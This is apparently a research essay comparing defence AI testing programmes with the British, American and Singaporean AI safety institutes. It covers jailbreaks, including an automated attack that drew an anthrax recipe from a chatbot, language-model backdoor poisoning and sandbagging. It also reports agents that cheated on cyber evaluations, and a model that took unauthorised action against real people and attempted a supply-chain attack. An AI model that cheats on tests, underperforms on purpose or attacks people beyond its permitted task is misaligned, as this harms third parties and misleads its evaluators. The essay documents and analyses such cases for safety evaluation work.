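Civilian bodies have been more open about attacking language models. CSA's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1* describes a contest that AI Singapore ran with a cybersecurity research office. In one track, entrants wrote programs that generate prompts to make a model misbehave, and in the other they built defences. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also runs red-teaming exercises.

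*Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (Kong, 2026) reports that a national exercise in November 2026 set hundreds of attacking AI agents against Singapore's cyber defenders. The agents could take over a simulated computer network within hours. The human defenders also had AI tools to help them prepare.

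## What reached the civilian AI safety institutes?

Britain, the United States and Singapore each have a civilian AI safety institute that tests general-purpose models, mostly language models. Official documents name the defence and intelligence agencies that the British and American institutes work with. There is much less evidence that they test models the way GARD, TrojAI and the other defence programmes did.

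Defence practice could have reached the institutes through people, institutions, tools or methods. Public records show institutional links, but they show the movement of people only in the case of the head of the British institute. It is at best plausible that the institutes borrowed methods, since no public record confirms it. There is no public evidence that they borrowed tools for their tests on language models.

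### What the three institutes test

The British institute has tested advanced models since November 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to a note that AISI (2024) added to an older blog post. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release.

Its cyber tests measure whether a model can find security flaws or break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Other tests cover chemistry and biology, because of concern that a model could help someone make a weapon. Alignment tests examine whether a model acts against its users' intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research.

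A high score in GARD meant that a model held up well when someone tried to fool it. Most of the institutes' tests instead measure how much harm a model could do, or help someone else do, so a high score is bad news. The institutes' closest match to GARD is their work on safeguards, which make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, because there too an attacker is trying to defeat the system.

The American institute is part of NIST, the standards body that ran TrojAI's test server. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate as leading unclassified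 evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) had described an order to stop reporting on leading models' capabilities. However, NIST has since listed a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks, and the center's website carries an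 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. Two of the teams in the defence ministry's Grand Challenge also worked at the university, but this is not evidence of a link, since a large university can house both without their staff sharing anything. The institute's most visible work is in international joint tests, such as those of how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak private information.

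### From GCHQ and from DeepMind

Adam Beaumont, the British institute's director in December 2025, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the wiki article *AI Security Institute*. GCHQ is the parent of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

A director's career shows where an institute has contacts, but it is weak evidence of who designed its tests. AISI's early hires suggest that its testing expertise came from AI companies and universities instead. In February 2024 AISI reported that it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, along with 23 researchers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, had released its testing software and had published its first results on cyber, chemical and biological risks.

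The government hired a director for the American center in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The center is part of NIST, so the NIST scientists who tested TrojAI's detectors could have passed on what they learned, but it is unclear whether any of them has worked for the center. It is also unclear how many people at the American and Singaporean institutes came from defence.

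### A laboratory, a taskforce and classified tests

In Britain the strongest institutional link is the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government launched in November 2024 with £8.2 million from its Integrated Security Fund (LASR 2024). Plexal, a partner company, lists Dstl, GCHQ, the NCSC and the AI Safety Institute among the other partners. According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the partners also include Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, whose defence and national security programme does research for the laboratory. That programme had earlier funded the Plymouth team's attacks on a navy test boat.

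LASR therefore connects the civilian institute with organisations that have studied attacks on military AI. But a list of partners doesn't show whether Dstl regularly shares test methods with the institute or only meets it occasionally to discuss plans.

The US institute has a more specific link through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. The founding members included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had received some of GARD's tools. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* also lists the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members agreed to develop new evaluation methods and run red-teaming exercises together. By May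 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

TRAINS is an obvious way for GARD's tools to reach civilian testing, but there is no public sign that they have. The taskforce's stated fields are nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The agencies probably contribute mainly their knowledge of these subjects. Someone writing a test on nuclear weapons, for example, has to know which steps are difficult and which are in any textbook, and much of that knowledge is secret. A weapons laboratory can supply it without any experience of attacking AI models.

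The center's agreements with companies bring civilian and defence evaluation closer together. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing in classified settings. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may take part in the testing and regularly give feedback through TRAINS.

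A month later, President Trump gave defence a larger role with the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department, which contains NIST, has a consulting role. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key part in the voluntary testing programme in August.

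Through TRAINS, a civilian institute had brought defence agencies into its own work. Under the order, a defence agency decides which models matter most, at least for cyber risks, and the civilian center keeps the unclassified evaluations.

### Inspect, Dioptra and the TrojAI detectors

The British institute wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it to the public in April 2024. To run a test in Inspect, an evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer. The procedure may be a single question, a long conversation or a job in which the model can use tools such as a command line. The scorer may compare the answer with a correct one or ask another model to grade it.

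Inspect and GARD's testbed Armory both let an outsider change one part of a test and run it again. But any competent programmer might have arrived at that design, so the similarity is not evidence of borrowing. Much of Armory's work was computing changes to images and sound, often using a model's gradients. A company that offers a language model only through its website doesn't reveal the gradients. The institute would have had to rebuild most of Armory to use it.

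The institute has since added tools for problems that did not arise with Armory. One keeps AI agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where they can do no harm. Others help people read the long records of what an agent did. Another, optstop, saves computing time by stopping a test once the result is precise enough.

NIST's Dioptra is much closer to Armory. It is free software for measuring how much an attack damages a model's performance, and its worked examples include attacks on image classifiers. Several of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that IBM developed before GARD began and that GARD later expanded. It is unclear whether CAISI uses Dioptra to test language models.

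TrojAI's detectors seem well suited to a center that has to look for backdoors in foreign models. They need a model's weights, which developers of closed American models don't release, but anyone can download the weights of several leading Chinese models, including GLM-5.2. The center could already run a TrojAI detector on GLM-5.2, though the result might not mean much, because the programme's best language-model detectors were mostly tested on backdoors with a fixed response. Neither NIST nor IARPA appears to have announced such a test.

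### Four practices compared

The similarities in method are easier to judge one practice at a time.

| Practice | Defence example | Closest practice at the institutes | Transfer from defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld test data | TrojAI's sequestered models | Tests built in-house | Plausible at NIST |
| Expert red team | SABER's government team | British red team attacking chatbots | Plausible, probably indirect |
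| Stated attacker access | GARD's white-box, black-box and blind attacks | Models with and without safeguards | Unsupported |
| Tester separate from developer | GARD's ban on holding both kinds of contract | Government staff testing companies' models | Unsupported |

The case for inheritance from defence programmes is strongest for withheld test data, because NIST has used it in both defence and civilian work. In July 2026 NIST announced a testbed where researchers can have their models evaluated on sequestered data, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). However, a different NIST division runs the testbed, and the practice is much older than TrojAI. NIST was testing speech recognisers for DARPA on withheld recordings in the late 1980s. If CAISI inherited the practice, it may have come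 from NIST's general culture, to which defence money had contributed decades earlier.

Like a military red team, the British one plays the enemy. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes testers trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute's staff have also published an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that works against the best-defended systems. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) The civilian testers have gone further than DARPA's on this point, because GARD's scope excluded inventing attacks.

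Attacker access means something different at the institutes than it did in GARD, where it depended on whether the attacker had the model's weights. According to NIST, developers frequently give the American center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can test these versions to learn what the model could do for a criminal if its safeguards failed, and attack the ordinary version to learn how likely that failure is. They need both results because weak safeguards matter little if the model can't help with anything dangerous.

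The two results could be combined in a score like DARPA's. Let $U$ be the share of dangerous requests that the model answers usefully without safeguards, and $S$ the share it answers with safeguards while under attack. The safeguards then prevent a fraction

$$\frac{U-S}{U}$$

of the harmful answers. If $U$ is 80% and $S$ is 8%, the score is 0.9.

That would be respectable for a road-sign classifier, but it could be very misleading for a chatbot. A truck passes each sign once, while someone who wants a recipe can keep trying and needs it only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

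$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a chatbot refuses 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an effective attack algorithm uses failed attempts to improve later ones, so the attacker may need fewer attempts. Safeguard testers therefore have good reason to report how much effort a successful attack took, instead of an average like the ones in GARD and TrojAI.

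The separation of testers from developers follows from having a government body test private companies' products, so it need not have come from defence programmes. It is also weaker in one respect than it was in GARD, because DARPA paid its defence teams and could write the tests into their contracts, while the institutes depend on companies volunteering their models. The 2026 executive order rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence. A tester who needs the developer's goodwill to get the next model may hesitate to embarrass the developer over the current one, though there is no public evidence that this has changed a result.

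### A shared vocabulary and some shared tests

NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, whose latest edition appeared in 2025, is the best place to look for shared terminology. A member of the American institute's staff and Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, helped write it. The other authors came from NIST, Northeastern University and a commercial AI security company. None worked for DARPA, IARPA or Dstl.

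The catalogue covers attacks on both image classifiers and language models, so it gives the two fields common terms. It uses "data poisoning" and "backdoor" in roughly the same senses as TrojAI, but these terms came from academic papers that the defence programmes also used. The catalogue doesn't adopt DARPA's own terms, such as "blind" for an attacker with no knowledge of the model, which suggests that GARD was not its source.

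The institutes have developed a shared method mainly by testing the same models. British and American staff jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. That November, American, British and Singaporean experts also led the first exercise of an international network of institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, different languages and whether it made false statements about a document it was given. They found that small differences in method, or in how each team hosted the model, could change the results.

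NATO's members would face the same difficulty if they compared their own robustness scores. The civilian network has begun to work on it by running the tests together, which NATO has not done publicly. However, the exercise involved no attacker and measured how well a model answers non-adversarial questions.

A later exercise, published in July 2025, focused more on security. The institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain's led on cybersecurity. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it met in Seoul to discuss good practice.

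### Other places the methods could have come from

Most of what the institutes do can be traced to AI companies, academic security researchers and commercial cybersecurity firms at least as plausibly as to defence. The British institute recruited from an AI company in its first months. In a typical cyber test, a model tries to find a hidden piece of text in a vulnerable computer system, a format taken from hackers' "capture the flag" contests. The institute worked with Irregular, a security company, to study how larger computing budgets affect such tests. It also worked with the NCSC on adapting software companies' bug disclosure schemes so that outsiders could report weaknesses in safeguards.

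Even the UK AI Security Institute's closest work to TrojAI, a study of backdoors in language models, had no defence agency as a named partner. The institute published it with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025. They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and that this number hardly changed between a small model and one more than twenty times larger. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would mean a very large number of documents for a large model. The finding makes it more plausible that an enemy could poison a model through the public internet, a risk that had also worried Sweden's FOI.

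Humane Intelligence, a civilian organisation, helped to run both the Pentagon's exercise on medical chatbots and a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias with Singapore's media and technology regulator in late 2024. The two exercises have a similar form because they shared this supplier.

The influence of academic research is the hardest to separate from that of defence. GARD used only published attacks, and TrojAI took its basic problem from papers such as the one on road signs and Post-it notes. An institute and a defence programme that use the same technique may therefore both have found it in published research. Defence agencies also funded some of that research, and DARPA was building a national range for practising cyberattacks years before anyone tested a language model on one. Defence money may have shaped civilian methods through universities and the security industry, but this is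 a much weaker claim than saying that the methods came directly from the defence programmes that began around 2018.

### What stayed behind

The physical side of defence testing had no obvious use at the institutes, because a chatbot has no camera for a printed patch to fool and needs no field trials. The institutes also didn't adopt the measures that went with that work, such as the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers. Nor did they adopt TrojAI's practice of building thousands of models with known backdoors, which would be very expensive with the largest language models.

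The more serious loss is that of known answers. TrojAI's testers knew which models had backdoors because they had planted them, so they could measure exactly how often a detector was wrong. Nobody has that information for commercial models. In 2025 the British institute recreated the arrangement on a smaller scale in a game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The institute reported on ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Such a game can show which methods work on known cases, but a model that learned to sandbag by itself may behave differently from one trained to do it.

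Language models also create evaluation problems that image classifiers could not. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A TrojAI detector could overfit to the published models, but it could not search for a way around the test during the evaluation. AISI also found that agents can do more with more computing power, so an evaluator who sets a low compute limit will underestimate them. This problem does not arise with a road-sign classifier, which gives its answer in one pass.

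During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, examined why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and tightened the security of its test environment. The institutes have to protect people outside the test from the model, whereas the testers in GARD and TrojAI had to protect the test data from the contractors.

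### The dispute over national security

The two older institutes defend their focus by arguing that the worst risks are national security risks and that governments know things companies don't. When the United States set up TRAINS, officials said that each agency would contribute its own expertise and equipment. The argument is strong for tests involving nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens, because a company cannot easily check whether its chatbot has revealed a military secret that the company itself shouldn't know.

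*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, warns about how governments judge AI for national security. Traditional safety engineering first sets an acceptable level of risk, then requires evidence that a system stays below it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced such methods with vaguer ones, which they call "safety revisionism". They believe this speeds up military adoption but lowers standards, and they want general-purpose models in defence to meet the same assurance requirements as other safety-critical systems.

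American policy gives them some support. The threshold in the 2026 executive order determines which models count as covered frontier models but doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. Developers can also release a model regardless of what the evaluators find. The government may have learned a great deal about what models can do from more than 40 evaluations, without establishing that any model is safe enough for a particular job.

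The criticism fits the British institute less well, since it has tried to adapt a traditional method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and weapons have long had to write them. In 2024 the institute published a template for arguing that a model lacks the skills to carry out cyberattacks. Such an argument no longer holds once models acquire those skills, and the later figures on apprentice-level tasks show that this can happen quickly. In 2025 the institute moved on to arguments about safeguards, which are harder to make because the developer has to show that the safeguards will hold against attackers who keep improving.

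A related objection is that a security focus narrows what gets tested. When the government renamed the British institute, it said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's output has nevertheless stayed fairly broad. It has since published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, flatter their users and disclose that they are AI, along with a study of political persuasion with over 76,000 participants.

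The American center has narrowed more. Its mandate mentions weapons, cyberattacks, foreign systems and competition with other countries, but not bias or ordinary errors that hurt the people using a model. With $10 million a year it has to leave out a lot, and there is a case for starting with the risks that could kill the most people. Yet the Pentagon's recent exercise on medical chatbots looked for bias and harmful mistakes, the subjects missing from the civilian center's mandate.

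## What did secrecy distort?

Both the civilian institutes and the defence programmes withhold some of their results. The effect is hard to measure from outside, because showing that secrecy spoiled a test usually requires seeing the secret part. The closest to a fair comparison is between two DARPA programmes on the same problem. DARPA ran GARD openly and the later SABER programme under security restrictions.

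### Draper's argument from cryptography

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, told the Open Source Initiative that all of its research was public. He borrowed his reasoning from cryptography. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted him as saying that the field had "embraced transparency" and improved by letting people "take a run at things". Cryptographers publish a new cipher and invite everyone to break it, so they can replace a weak one before much depends on it, and people have good reason to trust one that survives years of attack.

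Draper was also concerned about civilians, because an enemy could bring a city to a halt by making its self-driving cars crash. DARPA therefore wanted the makers of civilian systems to have the defences too. Draper saw little use in securing American software if it then had to work with vulnerable Canadian software. Foreign universities could apply for GARD money, and IBM's contributors included a team in Ireland.

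The analogy with cryptography is limited because a classifier has no equivalent of a cipher's key. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because its security depends on a short key that the owner can easily change. An attacker who obtains a classifier's weights can use them to compute adversarial examples, and the owner has to retrain the model to get new weights. Cryptography therefore gives a good reason to publish a defence method, but a much weaker reason to publish the weights of a model that an army is using.

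### SABER's rules

In the call for proposals for SABER, DARPA expected contractors to work at several classification levels, from unclassified up to SECRET. A lead contractor had to be an American organisation with at least three managers who were US citizens and already held SECRET clearances, plus enough cleared technical staff. It also had to show that it could get sites and a computer system approved for secret work within 90 days of winning a contract. DARPA barred foreign organisations and individuals from taking part.

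A classification guide sets out which facts about a programme are secret. SABER's guide is not classified, but DARPA sent it only to eligible organisations that asked for it by 31 March 2025, 19 days after the call appeared. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the missing SABER results are secret, waiting for approval or unwritten.

SABER contractors need DARPA's permission before they publish anything about the programme. DARPA gave two possible reasons, that fundamental research might not meet SABER's goals or that the work would probably reveal how military systems perform. In American contracting, "fundamental research" is work whose results the researchers can normally publish. GARD was fundamental research, so its researchers could normally publish their results, and it left out military systems for the same reason.

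| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | Civilian models and data | Military ground vehicles and drones |
| Foreign researchers | Could apply | Barred |
| Publication | Open to all | Only with DARPA's permission |
| Who can attack | Anyone who downloads the tools | A government team, using contractors' tools |

### What each programme could find out

GARD's researchers could learn whether a defence survived attacks by people outside the programme. If their testers missed a weakness, someone in another country could later find it with the same software. But the researchers could not learn how much that weakness would matter in a real military vehicle.

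DARPA's SABER call gives the example of an attacker who breaks into the store of data used to retrain a vehicle's vision model and poisons the data, so that the vehicle does badly in one kind of environment but still performs well on test ranges. GARD's testers could poison a data set and measure the damage, but they had no way to find out whether an enemy could get into an army's data store. SABER's red team can try to find out, because it starts without passwords and has to break in.

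SABER's weakness is that a failed attack is hard to interpret. The vehicle may be robust, or the team may have missed an idea that an outsider would have had. Draper said that universities, mostly American ones, had developed most of the algorithms in GARD's toolbox. An American university laboratory could still bid for SABER work, but its foreign students could not take part. One SABER contract attracted 51 bids, so the restrictions did not leave DARPA short of applicants, but we cannot tell from that count who stayed away.

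### Which distortions have evidence behind them

DARPA's documents show that public tests avoided the systems that matter most. In the SABER call, the agency warned that demonstrations in controlled settings "may mislead" about how well attacks would work in military use. It also worried that such research could make the Pentagon less willing to adopt AI. Laboratory tests may overstate the danger of a printed patch, as RAND found, or understate the danger from an enemy who combines several attacks. Secrecy is only part of the cause, because military vehicles are also expensive and hard to lend to a university.

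The evidence that defences suffer when fewer people can attack them comes from open research. The outsiders who broke thirteen published defences had access to the inventors' papers. If the inventors had kept their methods secret, their inflated results would probably have gone unchallenged. Secrecy could plausibly have the same effect in SABER, but nobody has published a similar exercise on classified defences. Openness doesn't guarantee outside participation either, since few outsiders entered TrojAI's public leaderboard.

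Open research has problems with reproducibility too. RAND failed to reproduce some published attacks, but it could discover this only because the attacks were public. The Plymouth team that attacked a navy test boat withheld its full report and data for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check its results as RAND checked the published attacks. This makes any error harder to catch, but it is not evidence that the team made one.

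The evidence that secrecy distorted the record is weakest for unpublished failures, although they are the easiest problem to blame on it. Dstl has not said how many missions failed when allied forces attacked robotic vehicles in Australia, and DARPA has released no SABER results. Classification may explain both omissions. But GARD was open, and DARPA apparently never published scores for the defences it funded there either, so secrecy is not the only possible reason for leaving results unpublished.

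### When keeping a weakness secret is safer

Suppose testers find a pattern that makes a supply vehicle stop, and the army already has hundreds of these vehicles. If the testers publish the pattern, an enemy can print it the same day, while the army may need months to retrain and update every vehicle.

Whether secrecy is safer depends on what the enemy already knows and how quickly the army acts. Let $e$ be the chance that the enemy already knows the weakness, $L$ the number of months an urgent repair takes, and $R$ the number of months until the repair if the public never hears of it. Immediate publication gives the enemy $L$ months in which to use the weakness. Secrecy gives it $eR$ months on average, so secrecy is safer when

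$$eR<L.$$

The table uses invented figures, with an urgent repair taking 6 months and an unhurried one 24.

| Policy | Months of danger if $e=0.1$ | Months of danger if $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 6 | 6 |
| Keep secret | 2.4 | 12 |
| Warn the army, repair in 6 months, then publish | 0.6 | 3 |

Delayed publication is best in both columns, but only if the deadline leads to a repair. Retraining may not fully fix a model's vulnerability to adversarial examples, and if the vulnerability can't be fixed, publication mainly helps the enemy. Secrecy is also more dangerous when nobody has to act on a finding, and SABER does not include repairs.

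The chance that an enemy already knows is high for general methods. RAND's attacker did nearly as much damage to a small classifier without knowing its details as with full knowledge. Even intelligence officials have discussed such methods in public. Casola and Ali (2019), in *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation*, summarise a workshop that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence funded in December 2018, with a session on getting round defences against adversarial examples. (The organisers asked about research goals, performance measures and training scientists, so this was a technical meeting and no inquiry into classification.)

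The case for secrecy is strongest for facts about how a particular vehicle behaves in the field, such as the terrain on which it gets lost or the distance at which a pattern stops working. These facts would be much harder for an enemy's laboratory to discover.

Secrecy can also improve a test. In TrojAI, testing on withheld models exposed detectors that had apparently memorised the published ones. The organisers of such a test can keep the answers from the people being tested and still publish the scores.

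### What Anthropic took out of METR's report

The clearest evidence of how withheld information changes public understanding comes from a civilian study, which covers the speed of AI research rather than resistance to attack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. It takes no payment for this work, but companies give it free access to their models.

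Anthropic supplied internal data for about eleven weeks and let METR interview its staff, as Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

The company had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

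Brinsa's critical commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains how redactions made METR's estimate harder to check. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of about 1.9 times. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It settled on roughly two partly because of evidence that only it had seen. Readers can follow the calculation but can't fully check why METR preferred its answer to a much lower one. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

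Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company called AI's effect on its research significant but put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, it was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR had read both versions and judged that the public one understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

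Here an outsider compared the two versions and found that the company had given the public a lower and more definite answer than its private analysis supported. No comparable check of a defence programme is public. Anthropic was protecting itself from competitors, while an army fears an enemy, but in both cases the organisation that owns the system decides what the public may read. METR at least had the right to announce that redactions had affected its report, whereas SABER's contractors need permission to publish any results.

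### Outside reviewers, delayed release and published methods

The most thoroughly tested remedy is to let an outsider see the private evidence. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR obtained further evidence on request. In May 2026, METR (2026) used non-public material to review another Anthropic report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

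Evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk that AI agents inside these companies act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the lighter redaction, since rivals gain less from reading about misbehaving agents than about faster research.

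Reviewers still depend on the organisation they review. Anthropic could refuse individual requests during the 2026 assessment, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that reviewers also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

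Each reviewer is also another person who could leak a secret or have it stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A defence ministry would have to expect more determined attackers, which is a fair reason to require clearances for reviewers, but not to do without reviewers. The US Navy's submarine red team of the 1970s worked in secret and still reported to someone outside the programme it was testing. DARPA has not mentioned a similar outside check for SABER.

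If a reviewer's access is not enough, a legislature can demand the evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) supported the idea in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, while accepting the redactions as necessary to get any report. A subpoena might produce more evidence in one case, but companies might then be less willing to invite reviewers.

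Delayed release is harder to judge, because there is little sign that the defence programmes have tried it. DARPA requires permission to publish SABER results and gives no end date for that requirement. The Plymouth team's procedure starts with the testers and the owner agreeing on how to disclose any flaws, which would be a sensible time to set a deadline.

DARPA has, in effect, published SABER's method and withheld its results. Publishing the method has been somewhat useful because outsiders can find the flaws in the scoring formula without a security clearance, but they still can't tell whether an enemy could stop one of the vehicles.

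## What did procurement incentives distort?

Purchasing arrangements often determine whether anyone runs a test at all, while secrecy limits who sees the results. Most of the evidence comes from American auditors, who write mainly about schedules, staff and contracts, and little about attacks on AI.

### Who pays, who builds and who tests

A research agency such as DARPA buys knowledge. It can tolerate a failed project, but it needs to show results for the money when a programme ends. Equipment purchases go through a programme office, the team that manages each one from the first list of requirements to delivery.

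The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains how federal purchasing works in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials write down what they need, compare bids and negotiate terms, then supervise the contractor. Most contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but the Pentagon can avoid most of its rules by using an "other transaction agreement", which appeals to companies that don't normally work for the government. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed four of these agreements with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

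A contractor wants to win the next contract and protect its trade secrets, and a programme office wants to deliver on time. A tester's job is to find faults, which may cause trouble for both. Many military testers also belong to the service that is buying the weapon. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a critic of Pentagon purchasing, as saying that these testers "ultimately answer to the service", whose leaders want weapons fielded quickly and may hope to work for the contractor later.

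A programme office can have a rational reason to avoid a test that would benefit the army. Suppose a red-team test costs $c$ and has a chance $q$ of finding a serious flaw, which then costs $D$ in repairs and delay. If nobody finds the flaw, there is a chance $e$ that an enemy will exploit it and do harm $H$. Assuming the repair works, the ministry gains from the test when

$$q\,e\,H > c+qD.$$

The manager will probably have changed jobs before the vehicle goes to war, so the programme office bears only a share $s$ of the harm. It gains from the test only when

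$$s\,q\,e\,H > c+qD.$$

In a hypothetical example, $c$ is $2 million, $q$ is 0.3, $D$ is $20 million, $e$ is 0.2 and $H$ is $500 million. The test prevents $30 million of expected harm at an expected cost of $8 million, so the ministry should want it. If the programme office bears only a tenth of the harm, the test saves it $3 million at the same $8 million cost, so the office will not volunteer for the test.

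Earlier testing can change this. If the testers find the flaw while the vehicle is still a design, and the repair costs $2 million instead of $20 million, the expected cost falls to $2.6 million and even the programme office gains. The Department of Defense (2025) guidebook for AI-enabled systems also recommends early testing, but for a more technical reason, which is that developers keep changing a model, so old test results soon stop applying. In a separate audit, GAO reported that weapons programmes named problems discovered in testing as a cause of delay. It suggested that better policies could let testers help shape a system instead of reacting to it.

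This calculation shows only what an office might do. The closest evidence is that the Pentagon's own operational testers worry the armed services could use faster purchasing routes to avoid required tests.

### The 2025 cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the DOT&E office in 1983, after poor testing had repeatedly let bad weapons reach the troops. It oversees the services' tests and reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. That independence has made it unpopular. According to Responsible Statecraft, a bill to abolish it failed in the 1990s, as did a later attempt to make it avoid "unnecessarily" slowing programmes. Independent assessments have found that the tests it oversees do not cause undue delay or expense.

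On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and at most one senior executive. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. He also ended all contractor support within seven days and put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge.

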